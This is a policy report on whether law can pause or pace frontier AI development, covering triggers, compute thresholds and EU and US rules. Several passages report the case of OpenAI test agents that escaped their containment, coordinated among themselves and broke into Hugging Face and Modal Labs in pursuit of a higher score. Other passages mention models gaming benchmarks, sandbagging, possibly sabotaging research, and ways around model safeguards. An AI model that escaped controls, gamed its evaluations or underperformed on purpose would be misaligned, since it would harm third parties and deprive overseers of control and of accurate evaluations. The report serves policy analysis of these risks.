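# Can Regulation Pause AI Development? Legal Brakes, Their Alternatives and the Advocacy for Them

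## What a pause on AI development would mean and why it is being asked for

A pause on AI development is a proposed temporary stop to improving the most capable AI systems, lasting until stated conditions are met. It would apply to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Chinese firms compete with them. Most versions of the proposal would not affect other AI, including the chatbots already on sale. An open letter brought the idea to a wide public in March 2023. In 2026 some leaders of the top companies began to call for slower progress, though not a pause, and President Donald Trump rejected the call.

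Whether a law could pause AI development depends first on how companies make AI models. They do this in several stages, and an inspector outside the building would notice only some of them.

### How a frontier model is made

Developing an AI model starts with a large training run. Engineers take a neural network, in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers, and use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to tune those numbers until the network predicts text well. The size of a run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A government could intervene at this stage, before the model exists, by controlling who gets the chips or requiring a licence for any run above a given number of FLOP.

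Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and further training reinforces whatever scored well. Much of the computing at this stage is inference, in which chips run the model to get outputs, much as they do when a customer asks a chatbot a question. That similarity makes the stage hard to police. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) points out that a company could even have an outside firm generate the attempts and send back the graded results.

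Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, then test what the model can do, including whether it can break into computers or help someone make a weapon. Lawmakers can require such tests and make a bad result grounds for an order to stop. But testing is also risky. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test.

Internal deployment means that a company uses a model in its own work, whether or not it releases the model to the public. The use that matters most here is AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described in *When AI builds itself* (2026) how its own coding had changed. In the company's first years, people wrote the code themselves. Later they copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 and 2026 coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were writing and editing entire files. A rule that covers only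 products on the market would not apply to this internal use.

Release is the last stage, and work to monitor it for frontier models is already under way, according to the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Release is the easiest stage to regulate because a company cannot sell a model in secret. But by then the model already exists, its makers may have used it for months, and a thief could have copied it.

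### Pause, pacing, ban and ordinary safety rules

The same person can support one way of restraining AI and oppose another, so the words need some care.

The first option in the AI Futures Project's proposals is a pause in the strict sense. The government would order companies to stop improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. It could enforce the order by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which would stop training but let them keep earning revenue. The group concedes that some progress would continue, since companies might stockpile training data beforehand and engineers would still find cheaper ways to run existing models. It proposes the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

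Pacing means controlling how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. For example, the same proposals include a rule that companies may use an AI model in their AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, so research continues with older tools. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the word more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He means that companies should take enough time to align their models (make them pursue what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. He adds that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The AI Futures Project, by contrast, counts a temporary halt as one way to pace. It is therefore hard to tell whether someone who signs a call for pacing would accept a halt.

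A ban has no built-in end. For example, in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Ordinary safety rules govern how a company works without limiting how fast it develops AI. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in the same month, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents and monitoring what they do. A company could follow all the guidelines and still train its next model on schedule.

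### The dispute over legal brakes

People who want legal brakes, meaning powers in law to slow, suspend or forbid development, start from competition. Every company might prefer that all of them slowed down, but a company that slows alone loses customers and staff to the others, so nobody wants to go first. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared this to the game theory problem in which two players each make the choice that is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Anthropic made the same point in a post that Olson and Schechner quoted in the Wall Street Journal: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead." A law would address this by binding rivals on the same day. Companies can stop alone for a while, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its own training in the summer of 2026 after its models' break-in,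 but advocates of legal brakes claim that none would do so for long enough to matter.

Opponents reply that a pause would fail or backfire. A national law binds only the companies within its reach, and a rival country could take the lead. An international agreement would need inspections, and Anthropic, in the post just quoted, conceded that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". A short pause might only delay training runs that are already planned, while companies stockpile chips and improve their algorithms so they can advance quickly when it ends. People would also go without the good AI would have done in the meantime, in medicine for instance. Opponents want policy to favour safer ways of building AI, because they think the danger depends more on method than on speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of losing control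 of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and how well they can look inside it, and he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet he also wants legal speed limits, so the two sides overlap. They disagree about whether companies in a race will take that care unless someone can make them stop.

### From the 2023 letter to Trump's refusal

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* (2023) reported that some supposed signatories denied any involvement. In a policy paper published the same day, the UK government promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation".

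The six-month length was not tied to what models could do. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal that the Centre for the Governance of AI published later that year, notes this gap and proposes that developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development in that case. The sample is small, but it suggests that a pause tied to evidence had wide support among specialists quite early. Amodei thought the 2023 request made little sense, and in his September 2026 essay he asks, "what would you do with the extra time?" In his view, researchers had little to study because models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively. He now thinks that current models give researchers much to study.

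The next big statement targeted superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. On 22 October 2025 more than 800 public figures and AI experts signed the "Statement on Superintelligence", as The Nation Thailand reported in *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, soon reported more than 50,000 signatures. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Because of these conditions, the demand falls somewhere between a ban and a pause, and The Nation Thailand called it both a "halt" and a "pause". Unlike the 2023 letter, it would let companies train their next models as long as these fell short of superintelligence.

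By June 2026, Anthropic was saying that companies should prepare for a coordinated slowdown. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors and each generation speeds up the next. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026) reported critics' doubts about this warning.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards and set up controls to keep them off the internet, but the models got past those controls. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, summarises the company's technical report. The agents turned an internal system for distributing software packages into a message board and used it to coordinate without human direction. Once online, they found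 exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's infrastructure to run code on 41 of its production machines, gain full administrative control of at least one, and download four private code repositories. Axios reports that the agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and that they did all this to get a higher score on the test.

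On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July and said publicly two days later that the agents were its own. The harm was modest. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, and OpenAI stressed that the test conditions differed from normal use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal-only research model, so no law about releases would have applied to it.

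On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As The Decoder noted, the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories want the means of slowing down to exist before anyone has to decide whether to use them, and they disagree about much else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has long advocated moving fast, said on a podcast after the intrusion that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

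In early September the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws joined in. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" and asked the companies to work on it together. They had just written three of the strictest AI laws in the country, yet their letter suggests they think state law probably can't prevent such a catastrophe without that coordination.

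Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over computers across the whole internet. This is a personal worry, with no calculation behind it in the essay, and the speed of the whole argument depends on it. His plan has three steps:

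- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

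He hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He also expects legislation to be slow. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him urging companies to set standards together in the meantime. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him.

Trump wrote in response on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. CBS News, in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), could not establish which rules he meant. WLRN reports that he also called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would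 "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The two objections conflict, since rules that would ruin the companies could not also be a trick to help them get ahead. Trump's more serious point is that whoever wins AI wins, and Amodei accepts much of it. His plan would keep advanced chips from China so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

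In November Amodei went further and outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still ruled out a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), replied that this objection seems to concern a pause without China. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined.

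## Deciding when a pause begins: thresholds and triggers

Even if every country agreed to join a pause, they would still have to decide when it should begin. A legal brake needs a trigger, a measurable event or level that puts it into effect. Drafters have five main candidates: the amount of computing used in training, a model's test results, how far AI has taken over AI research, an estimate of risk, and a serious incident. The basic difficulty is finding a trigger that comes early enough and is also good evidence of danger. A company knows the size of a training run before it starts, but size is a poor guide to what the model will do. An attack by a model is much better evidence, but by then the model already exists.

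### Training compute

For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model trains on. The 6 is there because each token costs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

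C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the European Union's AI Act adds safety duties, though not a pause, and below a threshold of 10²⁶.

The company does this calculation itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also accept a count based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. On the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 of them would take about 84 days to train the model above. A company that books that many chips for three months has a rough idea of the total, so it can report the run in advance. Once it knows that a model will cross the EU threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The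 guidelines tolerate an error of 30%, so a company could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was above 10²⁵.

The count's omissions probably matter more than its rounding. If a company privately generates 100 practice examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computing for all 100. But it may leave out exploratory experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. *Our latest work*, a list of publications by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, reports that final training runs account for only a minority of what companies spend on computing for research and development. In an early example of distillation, described in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its parent's capabilities for 3% of the compute. A parent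 trained under the same law would itself have set off the trigger, so distillation mainly helps companies avoid the threshold when they can learn from a parent that is abroad or predates the law.

People who want a hard limit don't agree on the number either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four name a limit above which they would prohibit training, and those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The 400-billion-parameter model would be illegal under two of them and would need a licence or monitoring under the other two.

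Even a fairly low compute threshold can miss a specialised model. ESM3, a biology model, took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold, yet *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it belongs in the same legal class as the largest models. The Commission can put it there by decision. That closes the gap, but the trigger then depends on a regulator's judgement, which is harder for a company to predict than a fixed number.

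### How fast a compute line goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as researchers learn to reach the same capability with less computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites published estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At the 3-fold rate, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3), so a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 10²⁵. At the 60-fold rate, the same drop takes about 7 months. A rival could match the 400-billion-parameter model while staying under the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after 14 months at the slower rate, or after less than four months at the faster one.

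The range is this wide partly because the two estimates measure different things. The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers only initial training, between 2012 and 2023. The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It covers 2023 to 2025, includes later stages of training, and measures catch-up, meaning how quickly developers reach a level that someone has already reached. For each level of benchmark performance, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. A weighted average of the slopes gives roughly 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold.

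Those slopes range from about 2-fold at one level to nearly 30,000-fold at another. Under the full version of the post, a commenter objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and still got 44-fold and 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew that claim but kept other doubts about the method. The author forecast 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about 6-fold. In the Epoch AI essay, which gives a personal view, the writer guesses 10-fold and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The exact rate is uncertain, but a lawmaker should probably expect a fixed threshold to need revision within a year or two.

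It is also unclear whether the fall would continue at the same rate under a pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer kinds of network at small scales and found that the newer kind's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress comes from scale, then limiting the size of training runs would also slow the progress that weakens the limit. But the conclusions extend to 10²³ FLOP, a long way beyond the experiments, which stopped at 10¹⁸. The experiments also didn't test improvements in training data, which could continue during a pause.

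The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A fixed threshold therefore soon covers every leading model, dangerous or not, and later misses models that can do the same things but were trained with less computing. Barnett thinks lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, but each cut brings in more companies and smaller groups of chips. He expects that controlling AI through computing would become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

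### Reinforcement learning and longer inference

This assumes that a model's ability comes mostly from its initial training. By early 2025, companies were turning to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around the size of the initial run could lose their effect just as risks from the new methods grew.

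Reinforcement learning adds ability after the company has finished the initial run. A law can include the compute it uses in the total, as the EU's rules do. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on models trained for legal work, follows the EU method and counts the chips used in each reinforcement-learning stage, including 32 that only ran the model grading the attempts. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training after the initial run. Counting the extra compute doesn't always help, though, because a company could add a dangerous skill through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of material, and hardly change the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the compute for fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of that for the initial run.

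Inference is even harder to count. A model that writes many answers and picks the best, or that reasons for longer, can do more without further training. In an example from *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if it uses much more inference. The figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold gap would equal more than four years of efficiency gains at the slow rate of 3-fold a year. The same paper finds that no existing threshold attaches any duty to inference. Such a rule would be hard to write because the same model can be weak or strong depending on how much computing its user pays for. But Barnett argues that if a model becomes dangerous only with a huge amount of inference, only large clusters of chips can supply it, and a government that limits training would already be monitoring those.

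### Measured capability

A test of what a model can do measures danger more directly than a count of operations does. Company staff, outside evaluators or a government agency would run the test, and the pause would begin when a score passed a set level. The AI Futures Project suggests using a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The measure would include some private benchmarks so that companies could not train for them.

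A capability trigger can stop the next model, but it can't prevent the one that sets it off, because evaluators can't test a model before it exists. They can examine unfinished versions during training, but a bad result still means that a dangerous model already exists in some form. Barnett points out that such a model would be hard to get rid of, since the parameters of the largest openly available models fit in about one terabyte, developers save many copies during training, and no one has a way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

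Models also reach the top of a benchmark's scale quickly, which the Epoch AI essay gives as one reason long-run progress is hard to measure. After that, a legal threshold based on the benchmark can't separate a strong model from a much stronger one. An index can add harder tests as old ones stop being useful, but its scores are then statistical estimates, and the method used to calculate them can change. Epoch AI moved its index to a new statistical model in November 2026 to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A law that used the index would have to specify which version applied and what happened if the threshold fell within a score's margin of error.

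Scores can mislead in either direction. Companies currently have a commercial reason to train models for popular benchmarks, which raises scores more than it improves performance in real work. Models can also cheat. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were after a higher score, so they evidently recognised that they were being graded. A falsely high score would start a pause too early, although that break-in was itself evidence of a dangerous ability.

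A legal trigger would reverse developers' incentive to score well on tests, because a high score could halt their work. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, argues that any condition in such a law will be either vague, such as an expert panel's verdict, or specific enough to game. Developers might sandbag, which means making a model underperform on purpose. A model that recognised a test might conceivably do the same without instructions. The AI Futures Project expects that evaluators could probably detect sandbagging by companies, by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability and using AI auditors to check whether the company had trained it to fail. Both methods depend on access that companies would have to grant. Even an accurate score would be hard to act on because, as Barnett notes, nobody has a good method for turning benchmark results into a level of risk.

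### Automation of AI research

Drafters could instead tie the trigger to the point where AI begins to speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project uses a milestone it calls the automated coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Barnett wants governments to act before AI can automate research. A model with that ability could discover better algorithms through inference alone. A limit on training would not stop this, and restrictions on human researchers would then achieve much less.

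Only the company would see the milestone approaching, and only gradually, through its internal use of models it may not have released. No company will ever face the choice in the definition, so an inspector would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how often engineers correct the AI's work or how much faster projects finish. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide by itself, because engineers might type almost nothing and still make all the important decisions.

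Members of the AI Futures Project are confident that the government should slow AI development aggressively from about the time the automated coder arrives. In August 2026 their median estimates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030, and each member was quite uncertain. They disagree about starting the slowdown today, partly because they expect the milestone at different times. Some think starting now would clearly be good in expectation, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. They also warn that by the time people agree the milestone has arrived, developers may have passed more dangerous ones.

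### Estimated risk

Compute, test scores and automation are all proxies for the chance of a catastrophe, and a law could limit that chance directly. In the AI Futures Project's version, several outside assessors would forecast the risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a legal limit. Because the estimates would cover future operations, the limit could stop a training run before it began. It could also apply when a company changed how it used an existing model, which would not trigger a compute threshold.

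As an example, the group suggests an average risk limit of roughly 1% per company per month. Three companies that each ran this risk for 18 months would together create about a 42% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. This is close to the 40% that the group's example treats as achievable, compared with 75% at full speed. If slower progress stretched the same period to 30 months, the total would reach about 60%, so the monthly limit would have to fall as the timetable lengthened. The group admits that its limit is enormous by the standards of other industries, noting that US aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

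The number would also rest on judgement. Assessors have no past AI takeovers to check their forecasts against, and companies would press them to report low figures. A government could use the system to punish a company it disliked, and an assessor's bias would be hard to prove. Assessors would need practice too. METR, which evaluates AI models, has published a report on risks at several companies, but the report contains no numerical estimates of the kind this trigger requires.

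### A serious incident

An incident, such as a cyberattack by a model or the theft of one, could trigger a pause without anyone having to make a forecast. The company, the victim or a public authority would report it. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The European Commission interprets this duty as covering cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems.

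A pause triggered by OpenAI's own report would have begun only about a week after the Hugging Face attack ended. OpenAI did come forward, but another company might stay silent if a report would halt its work.

Lawmakers would also have to decide how bad an incident must be to trigger a pause. If a break-in with modest damage is enough, pauses could be frequent, and rivals that had done nothing wrong would have to stop as well. If only mass harm counts, the pause may come too late. The AI Futures Project points out that after-the-fact checks don't work when a single failure is irreversible. A period without incidents would also be little evidence that a pause can wait, because Leicht thinks AI could remain just short of a transformative ability for many months and then pass it with a fairly minor improvement.

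### Acting early or waiting

Barnett concludes from these weaknesses that governments should act early, because there is no visible point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a system could start dangerous AI development by itself. Some losses would also be almost impossible to reverse, since a government can't withdraw an algorithm that researchers have learned or a model that strangers have downloaded. For now, though, he asks only that governments track chips, require companies to report capabilities and fund ways to monitor hardware, and he says plainly that this is not a halt. So his argument supports early work on the means to pause more strongly than it supports an early pause.

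The case for waiting to begin a pause depends on what researchers could do with the time. They could get far more help with alignment and governance from much more capable models than from today's, and moving too fast would also be most dangerous once those models exist. The AI Futures Project makes this argument against schemes that gain most of their extra time at low capability levels. Amodei made a similar complaint about the 2023 letter. If a country can hold back for only a limited time before its rivals catch up, it should save that time for when it is most useful.

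Waiting also has a weakness, because the same capable models might not be trustworthy assistants. The AI Futures Project worries that models could sabotage AI research or align their successors to themselves. The extra help is valuable only if researchers can check it, so the best moment for a pause would be when models are capable enough to be useful but not too capable to supervise. None of the five triggers can reliably identify that moment.

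It is also unclear whether slowing down early would use up time that a country needs later. It might shrink the American lead over China. But if US companies' security is poor now and improving, racing ahead would let China steal very capable models, and an early slowdown could leave more time to slow down later. Early rules would also set a precedent and give inspectors practice, and a government that planned to wait before slowing down might change its mind. For reasons like these, all the AI Futures Project's members support piloting a moderate slowdown immediately, including those who doubt the value of an aggressive one today.

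A compromise would be to pass a law now that takes effect only when a trigger is met. Leicht thinks it would be hard to win support for this even if someone solved the measurement problem, because voters reward lawmakers for visible results and such a law might do nothing for years. He wrote this in mid-2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack gave lawmakers an incident to cite.

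## What can halt AI development today: laws in force and company pledges

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law that pauses AI development when a specified condition is met. Both have rules that could interrupt some development, and AI companies have sometimes stopped parts of their own work. The practical question is whether anyone can use each of these measures to stop a training run, a company's internal use of a model, or a release.

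| Instrument | Training run | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Mostly no | Yes, within the EU |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | No | No, though California requires reports on it | No shutdown power |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | No, because review is voluntary |
| US export controls | Only indirectly, through foreign staff | Partly, through foreign staff | Yes, on disputed legal grounds |
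| US emergency statutes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| The company's own decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be in this class.

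Article 52 of the EU AI Act lets a developer argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the criterion for that category, or of learning that it will. This notice may well arrive before training ends, but the developer doesn't need permission to keep training while officials read it.

Officials can also request documents under *Article 91*. Under *Article 92*, they can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to it through an API (the connection that outside software uses to query a model) or through its source code. *Article 93* comes closest to a brake. It lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". According to the Official Journal's text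 of *Article 93*, this power took effect on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how far the Commission will go.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores its request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. It might still be willing to pay that if it expected a model to put it ahead of its rivals for good.

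The bigger limitation is that the Act regulates products. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Under another recital, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If an American company that has sold nothing in Europe trains a dangerous model and uses it only in-house to speed up its own AI research, the Commission has no clear power to make it stop. If the company already has a model on sale there, the Commission might argue that reducing that model's risk includes suspending work on its successor, but that would be a very broad reading of the text.

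Even a successful order to withdraw a model would apply only to the European market. Losing European customers would be a real penalty, but the developer could carry on everywhere else.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws specifically about frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. CSIS found that all three require a developer to write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts removed), assess whether its models have dangerous capabilities, and take measures to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

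SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would not bring its developer under the law. Covered companies must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including sending the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This duty is unusual because it applies to models that the public may never see. But it only requires companies to report, and the state attorney general's remedy for a violation is a fine of up to $1 million.

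Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. Unlike the New York and California laws, it requires developers to have outsiders evaluate them. Both of those states considered such a requirement but dropped it before their bills became law. California's SB 53 only requires companies to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

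None of the three laws includes a duty to shut a model down. California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the shutdown provision. Even if an auditor working under the Illinois law found a model dangerous, that law would not require the model to be shut down.

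These laws could still support a pause indirectly by turning a company's promise into a legal duty. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If the framework promised to stop training at some level of danger and the company continued anyway, the attorney general could seek a fine. But the company writes the framework and can remove the promise at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

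### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

In the spring of 2026, the federal government came close to requiring approval for new models. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, then said that officials were considering an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". CSIS notes that the order Trump eventually signed set up only a voluntary system.

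*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, tells agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

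The order attaches no consequence to a bad test result, so a developer could release a model the day after the government told it the model was extremely dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The tests concern cyber capabilities, so the order might not cover a model that was mainly good at AI research.

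Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause is often described as a refusal of licensing, which it was politically, but legally it only prevents officials from using this part of the order as a basis for licensing. Section 5 preserves whatever authority Congress has already given to agencies, and one of those agencies demanded a licence ten days after Trump signed the order.

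### The export order that took two models offline

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials had heard of a way around the safeguards that gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

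The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It had never before used one to cut off every foreign national. The letter required no new law or public consultation.

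On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

The order's legal basis was weak. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as China and Russia, while his order covered all foreigners. The other lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies, but it still has to show that someone is exporting the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's own export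 bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that lawmakers think the bureau doesn't have that power yet.

The government's best reply would probably be that access leaks some of the technology through distillation, since foreign companies can train their own models on the answers. The Harvard essay doubts that this is enough. The export rules don't treat handing over a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from the program to something like that code.

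An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The department withdrew it a week later, so the directive had its effect before a court could rule on its legality.

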